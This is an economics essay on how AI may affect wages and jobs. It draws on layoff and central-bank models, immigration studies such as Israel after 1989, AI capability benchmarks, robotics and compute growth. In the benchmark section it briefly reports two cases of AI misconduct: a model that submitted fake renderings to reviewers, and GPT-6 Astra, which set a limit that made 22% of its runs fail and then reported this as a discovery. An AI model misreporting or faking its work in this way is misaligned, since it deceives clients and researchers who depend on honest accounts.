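Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that even if layoffs destroy the demand that firms depend on, sensible firms won't hold back. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

They illustrate their argument with an industry of seven competing firms. If their numbers are scaled so that a person's wage for each task is 100, AI can do a task for 30, so automating it saves 70. The worker who loses the task replaces 30% of the lost pay from other sources. The worker would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's own products, so the industry loses sales of 35. The firm that automated the task loses only a seventh of this, or 5, and its rivals lose the other 30.

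Fitting AI into the business also costs money, from nothing for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. With N firms, the share of tasks that each one automates is

(70 − 35/N) / 100

Seven firms therefore automate 65% of their tasks. If they made the decision together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole 35 and automate only 35%.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gained per task | Workers' income per task |
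|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6 | 54.5 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

Profits and workers' income in the table are averages over all tasks, whether or not AI does them. More competition leads to more layoffs and smaller profits. A firm that holds back on layoffs still loses sales when its rivals lay people off, and it also gives up its own savings. Firms therefore have no reason to stop the layoffs, even when they fully understand what is happening.

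In the extreme case, AI costs nothing to integrate, and automating a task saves a firm less than the industry loses in sales. Every firm then automates every task, although all of them would earn more if none did. With the spending habits above, this happens only if AI costs more than 65% of a human wage. This outcome becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper, though firms still automate more than is best for their joint profits.

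### Would only a tax work?

A tax of 30 on each automated task would make a firm pay for the sales that its rivals lose. Seven firms would then automate 35% of tasks, the same share they would choose if they decided together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only an automation tax can fully correct the problem. They find that a universal basic income doesn't change firms' decisions, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. A tax on profits doesn't change them either, because it takes the same percentage whatever the firm decides. Retraining and profit sharing reduce the excess automation but don't end it.

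Other solutions also work in their equations, however. If workers who lose their jobs recover all their income, through insurance or new work, no demand is lost and firms automate the right amount. If they find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. An agreement between all the firms would also work if somebody could enforce it. By the same arithmetic, so would a legal limit of 35%, or a payment to firms of 30 for each task they leave to a person, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyse neither. Of the six policies they compare, only the tax solves the problem completely, and it has to be higher if AI produces more per task than a person does, because firms also automate to take customers from one another.

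It is also unclear how much the whole economy loses. In the basic model, firms always sell everything they make at whatever price buyers will pay, so weak demand lowers prices rather than leaving machines idle. Customers from outside the industry get the same goods for less, but the loss calculation includes only the industry's own workers and owners. Workers do lose, because their income falls by a larger percentage than prices.

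The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, seven firms would still automate 61% of tasks. But in a real economy, owners can spend in other industries, and banks lend out what they save. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a one-industry model understates the problem, since people who lose their jobs buy less from every industry. Their reply works if the owners' extra income goes unspent, but then the result depends on the same condition as Imas's. Competition can explain why firms wouldn't prevent a shortage of demand, but whether one occurs depends on savings and interest rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough to test their prediction of falling profits.

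### What the central bank can do

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) add a central bank in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. The richest tenth of households own the capital and save a lot because they value wealth for its own sake. Wages adjust slowly, so a fall in spending can cause unemployment. The modelled AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and what the economy could produce at full employment by 10%.

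Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, at its old level. Output starts at 100, of which workers buy 60 and the owners of capital buy 40 to consume or invest. The owners' purchases depend only on their income and the interest rate, and with an unchanged rate both settle at 40 again. But 40 is now 43% of output, so

Y = 40 / 0.43 = 93

Output falls by 7%, and workers bear the whole loss. Their income drops from 60 to 53. Fornaro and Wolf's equations imply that employment falls by about 13%.

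If the central bank instead sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same technology causes a boom. Output eventually reaches 110, and workers' 57% share is 62.7, more than they had before. Their consumption still falls at first, because their share drops before firms have built the capital to use AI fully.

In this model, additional human workers would also find jobs only if the central bank lowered the real interest rate. If the workforce grew by 15% and the rate didn't change, the owners would still buy 40 and output would stay at 100, so there would be no additional jobs. The newcomers couldn't create jobs by spending, because they would have to earn the money first. But because workers' share of income would stay at 60%, output would not fall as it does with AI.

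Full employment is hard to maintain during automation. Firms need fewer workers at first, so real wages must fall to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise. If the central bank prevents this inflation, unemployment rises. Later, when firms have finished most of the new construction, the natural rate of interest falls below its original level and may drop below zero, in which case the central bank can't cut rates far enough. Heavy investment in data centres today therefore doesn't guarantee enough demand once construction slows.

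Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on it. Either would limit inflation by lowering firms' labour costs, and would give workers more to spend. They aren't predicting a slump, and they call their choice of numbers highly speculative. In their model, though, Albrecht's reply fails only if wages are slow to adjust and the central bank can't or won't cut interest rates enough.

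### Too little saving

"Robots Are Us" (2015), by Seth Benzell and colleagues, also describes technology that makes an economy smaller, in this case because people save too little. People in the model work when young and live on their savings when old. Some write software, and others provide personal services that machines can't. As Imas explains, programmers do well when software first becomes longer-lasting. Later, firms have so much old code that they need few people to write more. Programmers move into personal services and push down pay there. Young people then earn and save less, and because their savings pay for the country's capital, the capital stock shrinks.

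In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The capital stock ends up 65% smaller, and wages are 25% lower. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

Everything the economy produces in this model is sold, because retired owners spend their money. Machines are scarce, so the return on capital rises. In a slump caused by weak demand, machines stand idle and interest rates fall. Policies that encourage spending would help in a slump but would make a shortage of savings worse. The decline in the model is also much slower, because each period lasts 30 to 40 years. Governments and pension funds therefore have time to save more, while a central bank may have to respond to a slump within months.

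## Which physical and relational work AI can do

Like AI, immigrants can't do all work at first. A bricklayer who moves from Mexico to Texas can lay bricks on his first day, but he may need years of English before he can sell insurance. Being able to do only some work therefore doesn't by itself set AI apart from immigrants. The comparison depends on which work each group can't do, and whether existing workers can move into it.

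### How native workers made room for immigrants

Peri and Sparber (2009), in *Task Specialization, Immigration, and Wages*, studied Americans with no more than a high school diploma, using the censuses from 1960 to 2000. They built two scores from some of the ratings in O*NET, a government database that records how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities. The manual score covers strength, coordination and dexterity. The communication score covers understanding and expressing things in speech and writing. Financial managers score 0.83 for communication and 0.23 for manual work, while drywall installers score 0.00 and 0.72. Cooks and cashiers score near the middle.

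Less-educated immigrants mostly took manual jobs. Between 1970 and 2000, the foreign-born share of less-educated workers rose by an average of 21 percentage points in the most manual occupations, but only 6 in those that rely most on communication.

Peri and Sparber then compared states and found that for each one-percentage-point rise in the foreign-born share of less-educated workers, natives' supply of communication work relative to manual work rose by 0.34%. Nearly all of the increase came from natives doing more communication work rather than less manual work.

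A booming state might attract immigrants and create office jobs at the same time, which would produce the same pattern without any response from natives. Peri and Sparber therefore used only the part of immigration they could predict from where Mexicans already lived in 1960 and from each state's distance to the border. The estimate barely changed, at 0.37%. It rose to 0.51% when they also allowed for computer use and each state's mix of industries.

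Immigrants added mostly manual work, which made communication work relatively scarce and raised its relative pay, and natives were moving towards communication work. Peri and Sparber simulated how this affected the pay of less-educated natives in the 1990s.

| | Less-educated workers added by immigration | Effect on natives' pay if everyone did the same tasks | Effect after natives specialise |
|---|---|---|---|
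| United States | 9% | −1.2% | −0.3% |
| California | 24% | −4.5% | −2.2% |
| Arizona | 29% | −8.2% | −5.7% |
| New York | 13% | −0.7% | +0.9% |

The model contains no capital, so the improvement in the last column does not come from investment. It is a simulation, though, and the low starting figure of −1.2% depends on treating high school dropouts and graduates as interchangeable. Borjas and others, who treat the two groups separately, estimate a loss of 4% to 5% for dropouts between 1980 and 2000.

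Workers under 41 shifted towards communication about three times as much as older workers, whose shift was too small to distinguish from zero. Black workers shifted three times as much as everyone else, probably because they had been more concentrated in manual jobs. Earlier immigrants did the same jobs as the new arrivals and showed no clear shift, so the third column is a better guide to their pay.

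### AI enters from the other side

AI first became good at understanding and producing language, the kind of work American-born workers retreated to in that period. Editors, financial managers and systems analysts are near the top of Peri and Sparber's ranking for communication, and all of them work mainly with documents. Roofers and drywall installers are at the bottom. A worker who wants to get away from AI would have to move in the opposite direction, from communication to manual work.

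Peri and Sparber found that a unit of communication work earned more than a unit of manual work in every census except 1980, and that the premium has grown since then. Natives who changed tasks when immigrants arrived were therefore moving towards better-paid work. An editor who retrains as a roofer moves in the other direction and usually takes a pay cut, unless AI has made roofing much more valuable.

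Counting the jobs that people can do from home gives a rough estimate of how much work needs no body. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman did this in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), also using O*NET ratings. They ruled out occupations that involve, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles, and concluded that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages, so they paid about 45% more on average than the rest. Kording and Marinescu's figure of 60% is higher because it comes from the pandemic, when many people presumably did whatever part of their job they could from home.

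Whether a job can be done from home is an imperfect guide to whether AI could do it, and for some jobs it overstates what AI could do. Dingel and Neiman count more than 80% of jobs in education as possible from home, whereas Kording and Marinescu put classroom teachers among the physical workers. Schools taught by video in 2020, but pupils learned less. A therapist can also work by video, but patients may still want a human on the screen. For nurses and builders, telework understates what AI could do, because they can't work from home but spend part of the day on records and estimates that software could write. A third to a half of paid work therefore seems a sensible guess for what AI could do without robots, if it were good enough.

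### How good AI is at paid digital work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of how capable AI is. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with answers that can be checked. In March 2025 it was about an hour. It is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

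The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

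A bigger problem for anyone interested in jobs is that these tasks suit AI, which learns well from problems where a computer can mark the answer. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and its staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Staff may keep their longest jobs away from AI, which would make the internal figures too low, but probably not by that much.

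The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring what an employer would pay for. It uses 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains how it works. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human reviewers compare this with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a person 11.5 hours.

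When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, with help from a second agent that played a demanding client and sent poor work back. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the score of its nearest rivals. Longer projects were not reliably harder for AI on this index, so a 27-hour horizon on software is weak evidence about whether a model can finish a 27-hour animation project.

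Whether such an agent is worth hiring depends partly on its cost per acceptable project. The projects were worth about $144,000 altogether, or an average of $600 each. In July the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per attempt. If it used the whole budget every time, its 16.1% success rate meant that each acceptable project cost about $930, more than a freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same budget, the cost drops to about $360. The client still has to check which deliveries are acceptable, which is hard to automate. AI reviewers overrated one model's work almost threefold, and the same model once submitted fake renderings that a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D file.

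In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then reported this as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard.

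Results on other professional tests vary widely. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test that requires work good enough for a real project to adopt. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) set very hard problems in *GDPx* in fields where they think AI could earn the most, including law, finance and chip design.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result, late 2026 |
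|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | A correct answer half the time | Tasks that take people up to 27 hours |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code that a real project could adopt | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Work that a client would accept | 41.3% |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | The standard for an employee | No model reached it |
| GDPx | Solving frontier problems in high-value fields | 12% |

AI can therefore do a large and fast-growing part of digital work, but much less than all of it. It falls short mostly in judgement and in noticing its own mistakes, skills that almost every office job needs at some point. So for now, people still have bottleneck tasks to do inside the digital half of the economy as well as outside it.

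### Driving, lifting and handling

Driving is the physical job that AI has taken furthest into paid service. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. At two rides an hour, that would take about 6,000 full-time human drivers. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

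California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A driverless car can be much safer than a human driver on an average mile and still fail in a situation that any learner driver would understand, and a regulator may care more about that failure than about the average.

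Robots that handle objects are at an earlier stage, except for industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million of these at work in factories in 2024, but most repeat a fixed motion in a place built around them. Humanoid robots are meant to fit into places built for people. Their makers publish many videos but few records of paid work. The company Figure announced in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, running for about 1,250 hours, or roughly seven months of one full-time job. Another maker, Agility Robotics, said the same month that its robots had moved more than 100,000 containers in a Georgia warehouse. In both jobs, the robots picked up one kind of object and put it down somewhere else.

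Robots have improved quickly in tests since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) covers five sets of robot tasks that the company has tracked since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best control system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, and then to 43% in three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. This matters for Kording and Marinescu's argument, which relies on robots improving more slowly than software. If the same model can write reports and move a robot arm, progress in office work may carry over to physical work.

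But a robot that succeeds 80% of the time needs someone nearby to deal with the other 20%. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real, rather than simulated, robots remain unsolved. It projects that within a year the best system could finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading test, for about $12 each. If such a task takes a person five minutes, someone who earns $20 an hour does it for less than $2. The projection also looks a year ahead from only three months of data.

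None of these results comes close to showing that AI can rewire an old house or wash a frightened patient. Physical work still seems to be the largest area that AI doesn't cover, though cost, reliability and the supply of robots are now as much the reason as limits in intelligence.

### When people want a person

People may not want a machine to do relational work even when it does the work well. Researchers can test for this by showing people identical text and changing only whether it is attributed to a human or an AI.

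*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the person had used AI to help. When the researchers let people choose who would reply, those who wanted emotional contact preferred a human.

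A study of poetry found a similar result. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 696 people to rate poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. ChatGPT's poems got higher ratings overall, but people rated a poem lower when told that AI had written it.

Purchases are stronger evidence than ratings because customers have to spend money. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received a sales call from either a chatbot or an employee. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When they disclosed it at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The chatbots were primitive by today's standards, but the drop was due to the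 disclosure rather than to poor selling.

In that experiment, customers' preference for people protected sales jobs only when the customers knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Without a rule requiring firms to tell them, the preference would do little to protect sales staff.

In other settings people prefer the machine. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Of those who could choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Human recruiters, who still made the decisions, gave 12% more job offers to applicants whom the AI had interviewed. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Greg Kestin and colleagues, compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 Harvard physics students. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

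Applicants, students and shoppers at a self-checkout mostly want the result, but someone who has just described a bereavement wants another person to care about it. Much relational work involves both getting a result and caring about the person. A primary school teacher explains fractions, which a tutor program may do better, and also notices when a child has stopped eating lunch.

All of these encounters were short and most were with strangers, so they don't show how a patient would feel about a machine after two years of daily care. No one in them paid extra every month to keep a human nurse or teacher, either. We would need to know the size of that premium to place care work in Restrepo's framework, where wages depend on how much computing it takes to make up for the missing person. If people would give up a human carer for a 10% discount, their preference would do very little to protect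 carers' pay.

### Where displaced workers go

Work that AI doesn't do helps displaced workers only if they can get into it. Call centres are a good place to look for such workers, because chatbots can do much of the work and the industry employs people in many countries. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports that call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, although this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

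In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Peri and Sparber, by contrast, found that native workers moved away from the work immigrants did and towards tasks that were becoming scarce. Many call-centre workers are moving into similar jobs, which the next version of the same software may also be able to do.

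Office workers who lose their jobs to AI may have little choice but to look for other office work. Someone who has spent ten years on the phone can start in another office next week, but needs years of training to become an electrician. The American shift towards communication took four decades, and many of those who made it were starting their careers, whereas AI's best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

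Freelance work should adjust faster, since nobody has to be laid off. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers and 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, less than many people expected. A freelancer's education, work history and ratings also became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers.

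A fall in the value of experience makes it harder for workers to stay in an exposed occupation by being better than their competitors. It also fits the idea that AI supplies work of decent average quality. Clients who want only that quality have less reason to pay for a good reputation, and those who still hire a person may be hiring someone to run the AI.

There is new work as well. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that freelance projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more hours than others. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, but people who can use AI well are plausibly in demand for now. These projects are also done on a screen, so they don't show people moving into work that AI doesn't cover. The clearest growth in that kind of work is on building sites, where Goldman Sachs estimates that jobs tied to data centres are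 319,000 above trend.

Platform driving has been a common fallback for people who lose office jobs. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes a warning from Uber that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", including those who rely on the platform as a safety net. Waymo provides half a million rides a week and has had little effect on the total number of drivers. But someone who leaves an office job exposed to AI and starts driving may have to change jobs again.

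### How to tell if coverage is becoming complete

AI's performance on the tasks it does worst is a better guide than its average score, because the last few tasks to be automated can keep up the pay for all the others. If models could do both the research planning and the coding at Epoch AI without anyone checking, that would matter more than another doubling of METR's time horizon. This has already happened on a small scale at Epoch, where Fable 5.1 became so reliable at making basic charts that the researchers dropped the task from the test and partly handed it over to the model.

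Evidence that AI can do physical work would be robots working paid hours, with few failures and no remote human operator, in places not prepared for them, such as private homes and renovation sites. Videos and simulations can't supply this evidence. Waymo would be close to covering all driving if its cars handled roadworks and police officers as reliably as ordinary traffic. For relational work, the evidence would be people choosing a machine for care and company as readily as they do for job interviews, when they know it is a machine and could have a human for the same price.

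If pay for electricians and carers started to fall, the cause could be machines that had learned their work or displaced office workers moving into these trades. If office workers were the cause, employment in the trades would rise as pay fell. If pay and employment both fell while customers were buying more wiring and care than before, machines would be doing the work.

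## How fast capital catches up with new workers, human and AI

When investment is slow, a country runs short of equipment for its immigrants, who usually arrive before anyone has bought the tools they will use. Slow investment can also prevent AI workers from being added at all, because the chips and data centres they run on must be built first.

### Building a worker and equipping one

Pay falls when workers, human or AI, arrive faster than the lorries, laboratories and other equipment they use. If firms are slow to build compute or robot bodies, fewer AI workers arrive, and firms have more time to add the other equipment.

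This example again uses the economy of 100 workers and 100 units of equipment, with equipment growing by 5% a year. The table compares 15 immigrants arriving all at once with AI workers that depend on compute. Firms build enough compute for five AI workers each year. In the last column they build the same amount, but from the second year on, better software doubles the number of AI workers each chip can run. People and AI are interchangeable in every column.

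| Years after the start | Wage with 15 immigrants | Wage with AI, same software | Wage with AI, improving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6% | No change | No change |
| 1 | −3.0% | No change | No change |
| 2 | −1.4% | +0.1% | −2.8% |
| 3 | +0.2% | +0.2% | −10.2% |

By the third year, one economy has 15 immigrants and another has 15 AI workers. Only the immigrants lowered anyone's pay at any point, because the AI workers arrived no faster than the equipment. If the software improves, there are 60 AI workers by the third year, most of which needed no new building.

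The example assumes that AI workers use the same equipment as people, which is true of a robot on a building site but not of an AI accountant, which doesn't need a desk. When AI does office work, the scarce equipment is more likely to be what firms need to put the results to use. If AI designs ten times as many products, firms run short of factories to make them and laboratories to test them.

### Israel after 1989

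Israel is the best-known case of workers arriving well before the capital they needed. In late 1989 the Soviet Union lifted its restrictions on Jewish emigration, and the United States made it harder for Soviet Jews to settle there. By the end of 1997, more than 710,000 people had moved from the former Soviet Union to Israel, raising the working-age population by about 15%. About 330,000 of them came in 1990 and 1991. They came because of Soviet politics, not because Israeli firms were hiring, so later changes in Israeli wages are unlikely to have drawn them there.

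Cohen and Hsieh (2000), in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*, found almost exactly the sequence the textbook equation predicts. Wages fell, the return on capital rose, firms invested more, and by 1997 both wages and returns were back where they started.

| | 1989 | Furthest point | End of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native wages, adjusted for productivity | Starting level | About 20% lower (1991) | Starting level (1997) |
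| Return on capital | Starting level | Sharply higher (1992) | Starting level (1997) |
| Yearly investment in machinery, as a share of the stock | 11% | 19% (1994) | About 15% (1998) |
| Current account deficit, as a share of GDP | Starting level | 8 percentage points higher (1996) | Falling after 1996 |

The last row shows that Israel borrowed abroad to equip the newcomers rather than saving more. Other events don't explain the timing of the investment boom well. Investment boomed despite the Gulf War of 1991 and began to fade in 1994, just after the Oslo peace accords, which should have encouraged it.

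The 20% fall is in wages adjusted for technology. The actual real wages of native Jewish men fell by 5.3% between 1989 and 1991, after growing by more than 7% a year for a decade. Cohen and Hsieh divide wages by an index of how productive technology makes each worker. That index rose by about 14% over those two years, so wages should have risen too, and the 20% measures how far they fell short. The index then fell by 11% between 1992 and 1997, which accounts for about half of the recovery in adjusted wages. Unadjusted, men's wages grew by 1.9% a year after 1991 and ended about 6% above their 1989 level.

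Immigration, too, caused only part of the shortfall. When Cohen and Hsieh simulate the Israeli economy with immigration as the only change, wages fall by almost 8% in the first year and are still 1% below their old level in 1998. The simulated fall gets close to 20% only when they add the swings in productivity. Even the fall of almost 8% is much more than capital alone would explain, since the simple production function gives a fall of about 2.5% when the workforce grows by 8%. Much of the rest probably comes from their assumption that hiring is costly. Each year, firms in the simulation close only about 17% of the gap between the staff they have and the staff they want, so wages must fall further before firms hire quickly.

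### Workers who arrive a little at a time

Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, studied the same wave and found very little damage to native pay. They argue that the number of immigrants overstates how much labour arrived. By 1993 the immigrants included 57,400 engineers, compared with the 30,200 Israel had before the wave, but few of them worked as engineers at first. Many took manual jobs while they learned Hebrew and looked for better work, and they earned about half as much as comparable natives.

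Eckstein and Weiss weight each immigrant by their pay relative to that of a similar native. An immigrant who earns half as much counts as half a worker, and counts for more as the pay gap closes. Immigrants' pay rose by 6.4% a year over their first five years. Measured this way, the labour supply grew gradually, and capital per worker hardly changed during the years of mass immigration. Average wages dipped, mainly because more people were in badly paid jobs.

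This method assumes that pay reflects what a person produces. If employers underpaid immigrants who knew little about the local job market, their weights are too low and the adjusted figures understate how much labour arrived.

The growth of Israel's capital stock suggests that capital did lag behind immigration, but that the country found ways to manage in the meantime. Capital grew by 3.3% a year between 1982 and 1989, by 3.7% between 1989 and 1993, and by 7.2% between 1993 and 1997. By 1997 it was about 18% larger than it would have been at the 1980s pace, slightly more than the rise in the working-age population. Almost all of this extra growth came after 1993, when most of the immigrants had been in the country for at least two years. Until then, some factories ran more shifts and more people lived in each flat.

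The extra shifts may also explain part of the disagreement over wages. A factory that runs day and night produces more with the same machines, and Cohen and Hsieh's index would count that as better technology. If this happened, native wages fell short of productivity by less than 20%.

Immigrants still bore much of the cost of the adjustment. Weiss (2000), in *High skill immigration*, estimates that an immigrant with about 25 years of work ahead could expect to earn $250,000 less than his or her skills were worth, or 57% of the potential total. AI workers don't go through such a period of underemployment, because a new model is as capable on its first day as it will ever be, in every office that runs it. The closest equivalent may be the time firms take to reorganise their work around AI, which Cowen expects to be long.

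Capital has less catching up to do when workers arrive in smaller, steadier numbers. The economist Chris Blattman quotes a study by Francesc Ortega and Giovanni Peri of 25 years of migration from poor to rich countries, which found that investment responded "rapidly and vigorously" and capital per worker didn't fall even in the short run. Firms can plan for an inflow that resembles last year's, whereas Israel's came almost without warning. Native jobs in Israel did not suffer until about a year after the immigrants arrived. *A Macroeconomic Experiment in Mass Immigration* (Hercowitz and Yashiv, 2002) attributes this delay to the immigrants' spending, which supported employment before most of them had found work.

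### When wages end up higher than before

Wages can end up higher than they were before the new workers arrived. In the model from *Immigration, Investment, and Real Wages* (Brezis and Krugman, 1996), a bigger economy has room for more specialised suppliers, because each has start-up costs that only a large enough market can cover. For example, a country with one large hospital may import all its medical software, while a country with ten can support firms that write it locally. Doubling both capital and workers therefore more than doubles output.

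A simple version of their production function is

Y = (K^(1/3) L^(2/3))^s

where s is 1 under constant returns and more than 1 if size brings an advantage. Suppose that s is 1.1 and the workforce grows by 15%. With the capital stock unchanged, wages fall by 3.7%. The return on capital rises, and firms keep investing until it is back at the world rate. Because each unit of capital is now more productive, that takes 17.6% more capital instead of 15%, and the wage ends up 2.2% above its original level.

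Brezis and Krugman also consider migrants who come only if they expect good pay. Investors may then wait for the migrants while the migrants wait for the investment, so neither comes. But if investors expect one another to build, they invest, which raises wages and attracts the migrants, and their expectations prove correct. Brezis and Krugman suggest that a government could bring about this second outcome by subsidising investment, or merely by promising to keep wages at a certain level.

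AI labour avoids this problem because whoever pays for the compute also decides to add the workers. It could bring the same gains from scale, which is why Trammell finds that wages rise under increasing returns. But Brezis and Krugman analyse a single jump in the workforce, after which investment has time to catch up. If the workforce keeps growing faster than capital, the economy stays in the bad first stage.

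### How fast firms are building compute

Compute is growing much faster than ordinary capital. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

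Epoch AI estimates that the number of AI agents these chips can run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents work through long tasks and have to keep a lot of information in memory, and newer chips are much better suited to that.

Several things could slow this growth:

- **Memory.** Epoch AI found that the factories which make the processors were not what limited the output of AI chips in 2025. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and in advanced packaging, the step that joins the two.
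- **Power.** By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and drew over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state.
- **Construction and money.** One of the largest data centres, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate.

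So far these limits have not stopped the growth. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than chip sales have grown. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growing 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the threefold yearly growth from 2023 to 2025. Computing power can also grow faster than the electricity supply, because each generation of chips does more with the same power.

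Funding may become the tighter limit, because the largest technology firms already invest about as much as they earn from their operations. To invest more, they have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings. Israel also relied on outside funding for its investment boom, and lenders provided it because returns were high. If AI's returns disappoint, investors will be less willing to fund it, and the supply of new AI workers will slow down.

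The memory shortage also shows how building AI workers can take resources away from equipping human ones. In a forecast reported by Android Authority in December 2026, the market researcher IDC said that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected shipments of personal computers, the main equipment of most office workers, to fall by about 14% in 2026. AI workers need memory chips to run at all, so adding them can raise the price of their human colleagues' computers in a way that immigration doesn't.

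### More AI workers from the same chips

If researchers find a way for AI to complete a task with a third of the calculations, the same chip can do three times as many tasks, without new data centres or power lines. Researchers can get more tasks from each chip by, for example, training a small model to match a large one or arranging the work so that one chip serves many users at once.

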